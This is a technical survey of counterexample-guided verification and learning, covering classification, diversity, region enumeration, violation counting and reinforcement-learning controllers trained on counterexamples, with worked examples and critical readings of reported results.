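Overlap treats all pairs alike, although some differences matter to an engineer and others don't. Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021), in *Counterexample Classification*, let the user define which differences count. The user supplies predicates, which are statements that are true or false of particular points in a run, such as "this message is unencrypted". The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

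1. Ask the model checker for a counterexample, and list every fact about it that the predicates can express.
2. Check that every run with all of these facts violates the requirement. If some run does not, the predicates are too weak to describe the failure, and the algorithm stops.
3. Drop the facts that the violation doesn't depend on. The remaining ones define a class.
4. Forbid the whole class, and ask for a counterexample outside all the classes found so far.

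In the paper's introductory example, Alice and Bob exchange messages while Eve listens. Eve can read unencrypted messages, and she learns the key after seeing one encrypted message. The requirement is that she never reads a secret. Infinitely many runs violate it, because any number of harmless messages can come first, but they fall into two classes. Either someone sends a secret unencrypted, or someone sends an encrypted secret after an earlier encrypted message. On two variants of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties use to confirm each other's identity, the algorithm reduced hundreds of thousands of counterexamples to a handful of classes that matched known attacks.

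The number of classes depends on the predicates as well as the system. Vick and colleagues show this with a number that starts at 1 and should stay there, but may go up or down. The predicates "less than 1" and "greater than 1" give two classes, while "not equal to 1" gives one. With "less than 1" alone, the algorithm fails because it cannot describe the runs in which the number rises. If the predicates can specify exact values and the set of counterexamples is finite, each run can have its own class, which amounts to listing the runs one by one.

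For the braking car, suitable predicates might be "the road is wet" and "a cyclist is nearby". If the car crashed on every wet road, step 3 would drop the cyclist predicate, and the next counterexample would have to come from a dry road. The condition in step 2 is hard to meet, however, because a learned controller may crash on some wet roads and not on others, with no simple rule to separate them, and then no short list of predicates will pass the check.

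### Keeping a minimum distance

If counterexamples are states with numerical coordinates, we can ask for one that is far from the last. *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants* (Batz, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this in a loop that proves upper bounds on the probability that a program with random choices will fail. The learner proposes a function that gives an upper estimate of this probability for each state. The estimate is valid if, in every state, its expected value after one more step is no higher than its current value. A counterexample is a state where this condition fails, which shows that the proposed proof is wrong but doesn't show that the program is unsafe.

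One of their examples makes it possible to calculate how little a near-copy adds. A program counts x up to 100, and at each step it fails with probability 0.01. The learner tries estimates of the form βx + γ while the program is running. The estimate is 1 after a failure and 0 once the count is complete. A counterexample at x = i, for i up to 98, gives the learner the constraint

0.99 · (β(i + 1) + γ) + 0.01 ≤ βi + γ

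which simplifies to

γ ≥ 1 + (99 − i)β

Here γ is the estimate at x = 0. It must be below 1 to prove anything useful, so β must be negative. If β = −0.005, the counterexample x = 1 requires γ to be at least 0.51, x = 2 requires at least 0.515, and x = 98 requires at least 0.995. After x = 1, the learner therefore gains much more from x = 98 than from x = 2, which barely raises the bound.

Batz and colleagues give the checker the last counterexample and a distance m. The checker looks for a counterexample whose Manhattan distance from the last one (the sum of the absolute differences in all the variables) is at least m. If there is none, it may return a closer one, so the rule never excludes the only remaining counterexample. The program multiplies m by a factor d when it finds two counterexamples at least that far apart and divides m by d when it doesn't.

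Distance between states is only a proxy for how much their constraints differ. In the counting program, x = 98 and x = 99 are neighbours, but their constraints are very different because the estimate drops to 0 one step after x = 99. The constraint from x = 99 is 99β + γ ≥ 0.01, and together with the one from x = 98 it proves that no straight line can give a bound below 0.99. A large m would make the checker less likely to return these two states in succession.

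The units of the variables also matter. In another example, a protocol sends eight million packets and gives up after ten failed attempts in a row. Once m exceeds 10, a difference in failed attempts can no longer satisfy the rule by itself, even if that difference is important.

Batz and colleagues used the distance rule with d = 2 in all their experiments on finite models. For a family of protocols with about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ states, the loop needed between 53 and 231 counterexamples when it succeeded. That is very few for so many states, but we can't tell how much the distance rule contributed without a run that leaves it out.

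### Asking for a clear violation

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2015), in *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties*, do report what happened without a remedy. Their controllers switch between a few modes to bring a system to a goal while keeping it in a safe region. The learner looks for a function of the state that some mode can always decrease until the system arrives. We can write each condition on this function as

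F(x, c) < 0 for every state x in some region

where c stands for the function's coefficients. A counterexample is a state x where F(x, c) ≥ 0. Their first version failed on most of the benchmarks because it needed far too many counterexamples. The solvers kept returning states close to earlier ones, and candidate functions close to earlier candidates.

They would have liked the state with the worst violation, but their solver, dReal, could not maximise. Instead, they ask it for any state with

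F(x, c) ≥ γ

for some positive margin γ (unrelated to the γ in the counting program). If dReal finds none, they lower γ and try again. They accept the candidate only when no counterexample remains at γ = 0, so the margin changes the order in which counterexamples appear but not the final verdict.

They also require the learner's next candidate to satisfy F < −ε, instead of just F < 0, at every earlier counterexample. This margin excludes a small ball of candidates around each rejected one. Since the coefficients come from a bounded set, only finitely many such balls fit, so the loop must end.

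Together, the two margins also keep counterexamples apart. For the new candidate, F is at least γ at the new counterexample and below −ε at every earlier counterexample to the same condition. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, the new counterexample must be more than (γ + ε)/L away from all the earlier ones. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and L = 2, it must be more than half a unit away. Unlike a fixed distance, this separation is larger where F changes slowly and smaller where it changes quickly.

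With the margin, the loop solved 17 of the 20 benchmarks according to the table of results, although the text gives the number as 18. The solved benchmarks took between 1 and 36 rounds, with a median of 7. This is the most direct evidence in this section that variety helps, but the before-and-after comparison is brief and includes no figures for the first version. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also note that starting the loop with a set of initial points can improve it considerably, so the margin may not explain all of the improvement.

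The three benchmarks that still failed ran for over an hour without getting past the fourth round, so the number of counterexamples was no longer the problem. A solved benchmark with six state variables needed only two rounds but took 2,996 seconds, 2,994 of them in dReal.

### Longest, deepest and most robust

Instead of excluding earlier counterexamples, we can change the objective and keep the best counterexample under each one. Goyal and Duggirala, in *Extracting Counterexamples Induced by Safety Violation in Linear Hybrid Systems*, define three kinds for systems that follow linear equations in each mode and switch between modes:

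- The longest counterexample spends the most consecutive time steps in the unsafe set.
- The deepest goes furthest into the unsafe set in a direction that the user chooses.
- The most robust starts from a state that one can shift by the largest distance, in any direction, and still have an unsafe run.

The method first computes the set of states that the system can reach at each time step. To find the deepest counterexample, it solves one linear program for each step at which this set overlaps the unsafe set. The longest counterexample is harder to find, because a single starting state has to satisfy the constraints of many steps at once. In a model of two water tanks, at least one run was in the unsafe set at each step from 33 to 78, but the longest stay by a single run was from step 34 to step 77.

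On a model of an electronic oscillator, the basic safety check took 8.2 seconds. Finding the deepest counterexample took another 0.2 seconds, and finding the longest took another 11.1 seconds. Finding the most robust counterexample exactly takes too much computation, so Goyal and Duggirala approximate it. They take the set of starting states whose runs stay unsafe for the maximum time, find its extreme points in each direction and average them.

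Different objectives do not guarantee different counterexamples. The set in this approximation is convex, so it contains the average of its extreme points, and the "robust" counterexample is itself one of the longest. On the oscillator, the deepest counterexamples for two different directions started from the same state. The method does not prevent such repeats, although one could add a blocking or distance constraint.

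The objectives help compare two unsafe controllers. Goyal and Duggirala compare two hand-designed cruise controllers that differ in one parameter. In the worst case, the first leaves the car too close to the one ahead for eight time steps and the second for seven, which favours the second. But the second also lets the car slow to about 10 units of speed, while the first keeps it above 13, so which controller looks better depends on the measure used.

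### From single states to regions

A counterexample to a neural network's decision is usually a single input. No list of single inputs can cover a continuous space, but a list of regions can. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which neurons are on and off, the network reduces to a linear formula plus a constant. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, so a single bad input identifies a region in which the network is easy to analyse.

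*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses this to list every region that contains a failure. The method starts from a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are allowed in each state, and a proof that any controller following the rule stays safe forever. A counterexample is a state that the proof covers and in which the network chooses a forbidden action.

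Fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the envelope's conditions are nonlinear. The method therefore replaces them with linear approximations, which can produce false alarms. A slower exact solver then checks whether each region the verifier returns contains a real violation. This check is manageable because its only unknowns are the network's few inputs, not its hundreds of neurons.

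They applied the method to networks that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft, with a separate network for each previous instruction. Each has 270 ReLU neurons. With the other aircraft in level flight, the method proved two of the eight networks safe, each in about 20 minutes. For one of them, the exact check was essential to rule out false alarms. The other six were unsafe:

| Previous instruction (feet per minute) | Regions with a failure | Hours to the first | Hours to all |
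|---|---|---|---|
| Descend, 1,500 | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb, 1,500 | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |

The first counterexample took longer to find in networks with fewer regions. For the network with the most regions, finding the first counterexample took about two and a half minutes, and finding the complete list took over five hours.

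Many of the 49,428 regions in the list can belong to the same failure mode. The borders between regions lie where a neuron switches on or off, so a single mistake that affects a wide range of altitudes and speeds can span thousands of regions. The list is complete, but someone still has to group its entries, for example with predicates like those of Vick and colleagues. In the worst case, the number of regions doubles with every additional neuron. These networks are the largest that Teuber and colleagues have verified, and they are very small by current standards.

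### Counting and mapping unsafe inputs

Sometimes it is enough to know how much of the input space is unsafe. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in a given range for which the network breaks its requirement. To compute it exactly, they use a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, they cut the box in half and repeat the check on each half. They stop when every box is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the violation rate is the unsafe boxes' share of the total volume.

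Counting counterexamples exactly is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably much harder. For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took between 3.3 and 3.9 hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, counts the violations in a small part of the space and scales up. It samples some violations, cuts the box with about half of them on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s such cuts, the box is small enough to count its violations exactly, and the method multiplies that count by 2ˢ. Each violation has a probability of ½ of remaining in the box after each cut, so the estimate is correct on average even if the cuts split the violations unevenly.

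To get a lower bound, the method repeats the estimate t times, divides each result by 2^β and takes the smallest. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, this bound is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that probability is at most about 0.8%. The same procedure applied to safe inputs gives an upper bound.

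For one network from a standard aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, CountingProVe placed the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. This estimate helps in choosing between two unsafe networks, but it doesn't measure how varied the violations are, since 3% of the input space could be one large region or many small, scattered ones.

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) locate the patches by sampling instead of using a verifier. Their method, ε-ProVe, tests 3,500 random inputs in each box. It labels the box safe if all of them are safe and unsafe if all are violations. Otherwise, it halves the box and tests each half, until the pieces reach a minimum size. If at least 0.5% of a box were unsafe, the chance that all 3,500 samples would miss the unsafe part is at most 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or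 about 2 in 100 million. The guarantee therefore holds for thousands of boxes at once with 99.9% confidence, but up to 0.5% of each "safe" box may still be unsafe.

On one of the two-input networks, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds, while the exact count took 234 minutes. Its safe boxes covered 78.5% of the space, compared with the 79.1% that is actually safe. On a collision-avoidance network, it returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They covered 97.5% of the space, compared with an estimated 99.2% that is safe, based on a million random samples.

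This error matters if we want to find the failures, even though it looks small. The safe boxes leave out 2.5% of the space, but only about 0.8% of the space is unsafe, so most of what they leave out is safe. The method also returns boxes that it labels unsafe, but Marzari and colleagues evaluated only the safe boxes and left using unsafe regions for retraining to future work.

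## Training a controller inside several small counterexamples

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, combine the search for small counterexamples with blocking clauses and use the results to train a controller, mainly to make the training itself safer. A controller that starts with no knowledge of its environment discovers an unsafe state only by entering it, so some failures are unavoidable. But if the controller can repeat those failures in a simulation, it doesn't have to repeat each one hundreds of times in the real environment.

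The method alternates between exploring the environment and training offline. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The controller explores the environment and learns from its rewards.
2. A statistical test interrupts exploration if the controller fails too often.
3. The method updates a compact model of everything the controller has seen so far.
4. A solver finds a small counterexample in this model.
5. The controller goes through the counterexample in simulation many times and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state.
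6. The solver looks for a different counterexample, and steps 4 and 5 repeat up to a fixed limit. Exploration then resumes.

### Exploration and the test that interrupts it

The controller learns by Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. When the action leads to state s′ and earns a reward R, the new estimate is

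(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (R + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in s′. The learning rate α determines how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The controller usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. In continuous state spaces, Ji and Filieri replace the table of estimates with a neural network, known as a deep Q-network or DQN.

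After each run, the test updates a probability distribution over the controller's true failure rate. Once it has at least 50 samples, it stops exploration when the odds that this rate exceeds λ are greater than a threshold β. All four main experiments use β = 1, so exploration can stop once the rate is more likely than not to exceed λ. If we start from a uniform distribution and set λ = 0.2, 10 failures in the first 50 runs are enough. With β = 10, it takes 14.

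With a low threshold, the controller therefore trains offline more often. Ji and Filieri warn that if the threshold is too low, the controller may stay in regions it knows to be safe and never reach its goal. The test restarts after each offline phase because the controller should now behave differently.

### Turning experience into boxes

The solver needs a finite model, preferably a small one, so Ji and Filieri divide the state space into boxes and label each box safe or unsafe. They look for the smallest number of unsafe boxes that together contain every unsafe state visited so far and at most a fraction f of the safe ones. The labels can therefore be wrong for some safe states, but not for any known unsafe state.

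The method starts by labelling the whole state space as safe. When the controller enters an unsafe state, the method cuts out a box around that state, with sides no shorter than a minimum length d. Repeated cuts would soon produce too many boxes, so the method also merges neighbouring ones. Two neighbours can merge if they have the same label and, for every action, their probabilities of leading to a safe or unsafe region differ by at most ε.

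Merging removes most of the detail far from unsafe states, where no action leads directly to one and the boxes look alike. Boxes close to unsafe states stay small. A small counterexample with only three boxes may therefore correspond to a long run, since one box may cover a large part of the state space and take many steps to cross.

The transition probabilities between boxes are estimated from how often each transition occurs in the recorded runs. These estimates can be poor for actions the controller has rarely tried. If the controller has taken an action only once in some box and failed, that action has a failure probability of 1 in the model.

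### Favouring failures that the controller is likely to repeat

To find a counterexample, Ji and Filieri use the mixed-integer program of Wimmer and colleagues with different weights. The weight of a state–action pair is 1 minus its normalised Q-value, averaged over the states in the box, so pairs to which the controller gives high Q-values add little weight to the counterexample. The weighting matters because a counterexample in a Markov decision process only has to show that some policy breaks the bound, and the controller may no longer follow that policy. Ji and Filieri describe this weighting for controllers that keep their Q-values in a table.

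With these weights, the solver may return a longer counterexample instead of a shorter one. The worked model had three counterexamples: A = {s₀a, s₁a}, B = {s₀a, s₁c} and C = {s₀b, s₂a, s₃a}. Suppose the controller has normalised Q-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three pairs in C, but only 0.1 for s₀a. The total weight of C is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. A and B each weigh at least 0.9 because they contain s₀a, so the solver returns C.

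A second change also loosens the link with size. In Ji and Filieri's objective, the term that rewards a higher failure probability no longer just breaks ties, because its coefficient is more than half the largest label weight instead of half the smallest positive one. Adding a low-weight label can then improve the objective merely because it makes failure more likely. Ji and Filieri call the resulting counterexamples "(near-)minimal".

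To find the next counterexample, the method forbids one or more of the pairs already used, choosing them in random order. In the worked model with equal weights, forbidding one of the two pairs in A leads to B or to C, depending on the pair. With a limit of two counterexamples, the controller is equally likely to train on A and B or on A and C. Ji and Filieri expect the random order to increase diversity both within a phase and between phases, but they don't measure it. No constraint requires a counterexample to differ from earlier ones by more than the forbidden pairs.

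### Repeating the failure in simulation

A simulated run starts in the initial state. The method looks up the box that contains this state, takes the action that the counterexample assigns to that box, and samples the next box from the counterexample's transition probabilities. It then picks a recorded transition in which the same action led from the first box to the second, and the controller learns from that transition as if it had just happened. The run continues from the new box.

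The controller receives a penalty if the run reaches an unsafe box. If the records contain no matching transition, the method discards the run. A matching transition can be missing because the model wrongly labels a safe state as unsafe, so discarding the run prevents some incorrect penalties. A recorded transition only has to start in the right box, so one simulated run can combine pieces of several real ones.

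The simulation never leaves the counterexample, so every run ends in failure unless the method discards the run or the run reaches a length limit. The controller therefore doesn't practise escaping the counterexample. It only lowers its estimates for the actions that led to failure, which makes it more likely to choose other actions when it returns to the real environment, though no action is ruled out.

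Because of the Q-learning rule, training on several counterexamples can help even if they look similar. Suppose the controller in the worked model has value estimates of 0.6 for action a in s₁ and 0.5 for action c. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, its estimate for s₀a tends towards 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Training inside A pushes the estimate for s₁a down towards a penalty of −1. But the estimate for s₀a depends on the best action in s₁, which is now c, so it falls only to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The controller may therefore still go to s₁, where action c also breaks the bound.

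If the controller also trains inside B, both estimates in s₁ fall, and the estimate for s₀a can fall towards −0.9. Training on A and C would not have this effect, even though C shares no pair with A and B shares one. An engineer who sees A can forbid s₀a, but Q-learning lowers the value of an early action only after every continuation that looked good has turned out badly. The overlap between two counterexamples therefore poorly predicts how much a Q-learning controller gains from the second one.

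### The two limits on offline training

The user sets the maximum number of counterexamples per offline phase and the number of simulated runs inside each. The product of these two numbers is the maximum number of simulated runs in a phase. These runs reuse recorded transitions, so they need computing time but no further interaction with the environment.

The table shows what an average phase used in the four main experiments, which ran on an ordinary laptop. The per-phase figures are products of the reported averages.

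| Environment | Counterexamples per phase | Runs per counterexample | Simulated runs per phase | Solver time per counterexample | Solver time per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.08 s | about 0.5 s |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 11 | 100 | 1,100 | 0.71 s | about 8 s |
| HybridGrid | 19 | 50 | 950 | 2.31 s | about 44 s |
| MarsRover | 21 | 50 | 1,050 | 3.87 s | about 81 s |

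Solver times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.07 seconds on MarsRover, but they stayed low because the abstraction is small. It reduces DiscreteGrid from 3,200 states to 30, and the continuous spaces of HybridGrid and MarsRover to 41 and 149 states. FrozenLake8x8 shrinks much less, from 64 states to 50.

For a fixed number of simulated runs, training on more counterexamples leaves fewer runs for each. The number of repetitions needed depends partly on the learning rate, α. In DiscreteGrid, where α = 0.9, two penalties move an estimate 99% of the way from zero to the penalty. In FrozenLake8x8, where α = 0.1, it takes 22 penalties to move it 90% of the way.

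In an appendix, Ji and Filieri vary the number of simulated runs per counterexample on FrozenLake8x8, with three sizes of penalty. Averaged over the penalties, the share of safe runs during exploration was 43.3% with 20 simulated runs, 43.0% with 50 and 45.0% with 100. Five times as much simulation therefore raised that share by less than two percentage points. The extra runs might have been better used on additional counterexamples, but the experiment did not vary the limit on the number of counterexamples.

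### Results in four environments

In all four environments, the controller moves up, down, left or right and tries to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state:

- DiscreteGrid is a grid with two goals that the controller must visit in order. It moves in a random direction 15% of the time.
- FrozenLake8x8 is a slippery grid with holes. The controller moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side.
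- HybridGrid has the same layout as DiscreteGrid, but positions are continuous and the length of each move is random.
- MarsRover uses a map of part of Mars, also with continuous positions and random distances. Boxes can't match the shape of its unsafe regions exactly.

The permitted failure probability λ is 0.35 in FrozenLake8x8 and 0.2 in the other environments. The baselines are ordinary Q-learning in the two discrete environments and ordinary DQN in the two continuous ones. In the discrete environments, Ji and Filieri also compare their method with LCRL, which adjusts the rewards during exploration to encourage behaviour that meets the requirement. The results are averages over ten full training runs. Safety here means the share of exploration runs without a failure.

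| Environment | Target safety (1 − λ) | Safety: baseline | Safety: LCRL | Safety: counterexamples | Reward: baseline | Reward: LCRL | Reward: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.387 | 0.572 | 0.924 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.401 | 0.443 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| HybridGrid | 0.80 | 0.548 | – | 0.687 | 0.753 | – | 0.78 |
| MarsRover | 0.80 | 0.681 | – | 0.775 | 0.947 | – | 0.86 |

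Counterexample training was safer than the baselines in every environment. According to the abstract, Ji and Filieri reduced safety violations by 40.3% on average compared with ordinary Q-learning and DQN, but this overstates the gain. The table shows that 40.3% is the average relative increase in the safety rate, as the paper's introduction describes it. Violations fell by about 29% on average.

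| Environment | Relative rise in safety | Relative fall in failures |
|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 91% | 39% |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 31% | 16% |
| HybridGrid | 25% | 31% |
| MarsRover | 14% | 29% |
| Average | 40% | 29% |

The two measures differ most where the baseline is very unsafe. In DiscreteGrid, safety nearly doubled, from 0.299 to 0.572, while failures fell by 39%, from 0.701 to 0.428. Without DiscreteGrid, the average rise in safety would be only 23%. Similarly, the reported improvement of 29.1% over LCRL corresponds to a 19% fall in violations.

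None of the average safety rates reaches its target. The averages cover all of training, including the early runs with an untrained controller, so a controller can meet the requirement by the end and still have a low average. In DiscreteGrid, for example, the method needed no offline phase after the first 1,000 runs. FrozenLake8x8 took longer to settle because the outcome of each move is so uncertain, and it triggered offline training more often than the other environments.

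The reward was at least as high as the baseline's except on MarsRover, where it fell about 9%, from 0.947 to 0.86. Ji and Filieri suggest that safer exploration may take longer to find the best policy. The abstraction may also have contributed, since it could place up to 15% of the visited safe states in unsafe boxes on MarsRover, compared with 5% elsewhere. The neural network is another possible cause, because a penalty that would change only one entry in a table can also change a network's estimates for unrelated states, a side effect of retraining that Kresse and colleagues warn about.

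### What the comparison leaves open

The experiments compare the whole method with controllers that do no offline training. A controller trained on counterexamples receives hundreds of additional learning updates in every phase and extra penalties for failing, so some of the improvement may come simply from revisiting old failures. Giving the baseline the same number of updates on randomly chosen recorded failures could test this.

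The remaining tests in the appendix, all on FrozenLake8x8, vary the penalty and the settings of the Bayesian test. Changing the penalty from −0.1 to −1 did not consistently affect safety. The threshold β mattered more. With β = 10, the safety rate was between 36.8% and 39.6%, compared with 44.3% in the main experiment and 33.9% for ordinary Q-learning. Waiting for stronger evidence before each offline phase therefore lost much of the safety gain. Ji and Filieri also show how the false-positive limit f and the merging tolerance ε change the abstraction.

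No experiment isolates the effect of the counterexamples' size or diversity. To test size, one could add unnecessary pairs to each counterexample and see whether the controller learns more slowly. Ji and Filieri suggest accepting larger counterexamples to reduce solver time, but they don't try it. To test diversity, one could compare 500 simulated runs inside one counterexample with 50 runs inside each of ten. The example with A and B suggests that the ten would help more, at least for Q-learning, but the experiments can't confirm this.

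### When the method converges

The first of Ji and Filieri's two long-run claims is that the share of safe states in unsafe boxes falls below any chosen level, with probability as close to 1 as we like. They use a standard result from learning theory on how many samples it takes to learn a simple shape. For ten boxes in two dimensions, an error of at most 5% and 95% confidence, their formula gives hundreds of thousands of samples, which they consider far more than practical cases require.

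This claim depends on whether the boxes can describe the unsafe region. If a safe gap between two unsafe regions is narrower than the minimum length d, it may stay in an unsafe box no matter how many samples the controller collects. Offline training then discourages the controller from using the gap, even if the best policy has to pass through it. A smaller d or more flexible shapes would reduce the problem but would require more computation.

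The second claim is that if some policy earns the highest possible reward and also meets the safety requirement, the process eventually converges to such a policy. Q-learning is known to find a best policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Offline training makes some actions less likely but never rules them out, so this condition still holds as long as the controller always keeps some chance of acting at random. Once exploration has settled on a safe policy with the highest reward and the abstraction has also settled, the test interrupts exploration only for an occasional false alarm.

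The result for Q-learning covers finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't guarantee convergence for the neural networks in HybridGrid and MarsRover. It also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so a user who stops training after a few thousand runs has no proof that the current controller is safe.

If every policy with the highest reward is unsafe, exploration and offline training push the controller's estimates in opposite directions. Suppose the quickest route to a goal crosses thin ice and fails 30% of the time, the requirement allows at most 20%, and a safe detour earns less reward. Exploration raises the estimates for the ice route until the test interrupts it, and offline training lowers them again. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the estimates may oscillate and that the controller will still end up on the unsafe route in the long run. Offline training only reduces failures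 in the meantime. They leave the designer to relax the requirement or decide between reward and safety, for example by limiting how often the method can reuse the same counterexample.

### A similar loop with a control group

More recent methods train controllers on counterexamples from other kinds of verifier. Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, treat the verifier as an expert that corrects the controller whenever its policy fails. On Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, their method as a whole reduced the number of training runs by up to 70%.

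*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of control experiment that Ji and Filieri's method lacks, though it doesn't build on that method. Its controllers are decision trees, and its verifier tracks boxes or similar sets of reachable states step by step until one leaves the safe region. The method then traces the violation back several steps and starts half of the new training runs from there. In the control version, all training runs start from the usual states, and everything else is the same, including the 100,000 simulated steps per round.

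On CartPole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the verifier could initially prove safety for an average of 63.8 steps. With counterexamples, this rose to at least 85.1 steps after two rounds, while the control needed ten rounds to reach that level. Counterexamples therefore saved about 800,000 simulated steps. No controller reached the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The average reward fell from 496 to 423 with counterexamples, compared with 477 in the control. König and colleagues think this may be because training runs ended after 200 steps, while the reward is measured over 500.

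The benefit was less clear on MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to build up enough speed to leave a valley. Of the 60 controllers trained with counterexamples, 53 ended with a complete proof that they reach the goal in time, compared with 46 of 60 in the control. In 11 of the 60 matched pairs, only the version with counterexamples succeeded, and in 4 only the control did. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

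Unlike Ji and Filieri's simulations, these training runs let the controller choose its own actions, so it can practise avoiding the failure, but every step uses the simulator. A run that begins at the violation leaves the controller nothing to learn, so the runs start some steps before it. For CartPole, König and colleagues considered going back 2, 6, 10 or 14 steps and chose 10 after a random search of 25 combinations of settings. They don't report how much worse the other distances were.

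They also give every counterexample region the same chance of supplying a starting state, whatever its volume, so that one large region doesn't supply most of them. However, if the verifier splits one failure mode into a hundred boxes, that mode is a hundred times as likely to supply a starting state as a mode that fits in a single box.

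## How the size of a counterexample affects the cost of learning from it

Suppose we have 600 simulated steps left for training on two counterexamples, A and C from the worked model. A run inside A reaches the unsafe state in two steps, and a run inside C takes three. We can replay A 300 times, C 200 times, or each of them 120 times. The main argument for small counterexamples is that they allow more replays in the same number of steps, and speed is also why Ji and Filieri want them. This calculation doesn't account for how much the controller learns from each replay.

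In Q-learning, a longer counterexample can need more replays as well as more steps per replay, because each replay from start to failure carries the penalty back by only one action. The first replay lowers the estimate for the last action, the second starts to lower the estimate for the action before it, and so on. Suppose all estimates start at zero, the penalty is −1, the learning rate is 0.1, later rewards are not discounted, and only the first state offers a choice of actions. The estimate for the first action then gets halfway to the penalty after 17 replays of a two-step counterexample (34 steps) or 27 replays of a three-step one (81 steps). The extra step therefore multiplies the total number of steps by 2.4, compared with 1.5 if both counterexamples needed the same number of replays.

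Longer counterexamples take more steps to learn from, partly because of the order of the updates. With a learning rate of 1, a ten-step run needs ten replays, or 100 steps, before the penalty reaches the first action. If the learner stores the run and updates the last action first, one replay is enough.

A counterexample can also be too short to be useful. The last half second before a car hits an obstacle is quick to replay, but by then the car is in the losing set, where no action can prevent the crash. Shortening a failure also takes additional runs.

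### Minimal counterexamples

Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, asked whether a counterexample-guided loop can learn more if the checker always returns the smallest counterexample. The idea came from debugging, where a small failure helps an engineer locate the fault. They describe a candidate program by the set of behaviours it allows, so a counterexample is a behaviour that the candidate allows but the requirement forbids. They number all behaviours in order of size, for example by the length of the run. The learner also receives a stream of behaviours that the requirement allows, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right program.

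In one example, the learner has to find a rectangle with corners at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and its first guess is the whole plane. If the size of a point is x² + y², the smallest counterexamples are (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which together fix all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample such as (0, 1000) shows only that the top side is below 1,000, which leaves infinitely many possible rectangles. It therefore seems that a learner given minimal counterexamples should be able to find programs that other learners can't.

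Jha and Seshia prove that this is wrong: any class of programs that a loop can learn from minimal counterexamples, it can also learn from arbitrary ones. The proof shows how the learner can find the minimal counterexample for itself:

1. The learner proposes a candidate and receives an arbitrary counterexample, say behaviour number 1,000. The smallest counterexample has this number or a lower one.
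2. It cuts the candidate down to behaviour 0 alone and submits that to the checker, then does the same with behaviour 1, behaviour 2 and so on.
3. The first of these tiny candidates that the checker rejects contains the minimal counterexample.
4. The learner continues exactly as it would have done if the checker had returned this counterexample in the first place.

This takes at most 1,000 extra queries, and the learner only has to store its current position in the search. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, a longer paper on the same theory, points out that binary search is faster. The learner can submit the first half of the range in a single query and keep halving, which takes about ten queries.

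The argument requires a checker that accepts such tailor-made candidates and never misses a counterexample. A falsifier can miss counterexamples, so relying on one doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the minimum.

### Bounded counterexamples

A checker that returns the smallest counterexample still returns a long one if all of them are long. Many practical tools stop at a fixed limit, such as 100 steps, and this does reduce what the loop can learn. Suppose the requirement either allows every run or forbids exactly one, and the learner has to find out which. If the checker has no limit, the learner can propose a program that allows every run, and the checker will return the forbidden run if there is one. But if the forbidden run has 150 steps, a checker with a limit of 100 never reports it. Seeing any finite number of allowed runs doesn't settle the question either, because the forbidden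 run could be one the learner hasn't seen.

Jha and Seshia also consider a limit that moves. Here the checker returns only counterexamples that are smaller than some allowed behaviour the learner has already received, since a failure that resembles a correct run is easier to diagnose. This limit fails if the requirement allows either all runs or only those up to some unknown length. Every forbidden run is then longer than every allowed one, so the checker never reports any. (The classes in the paper's own proofs for the two limits are slightly different, and a learner could in fact identify them from the allowed behaviours alone. The two classes described here avoid that problem.)

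| Counterexamples that the checker returns | Learner with limited memory | Learner with unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest | Learns the same classes as with arbitrary ones | Learns the same classes |
| Only those below a fixed size | Learns fewer classes | Learns fewer classes |
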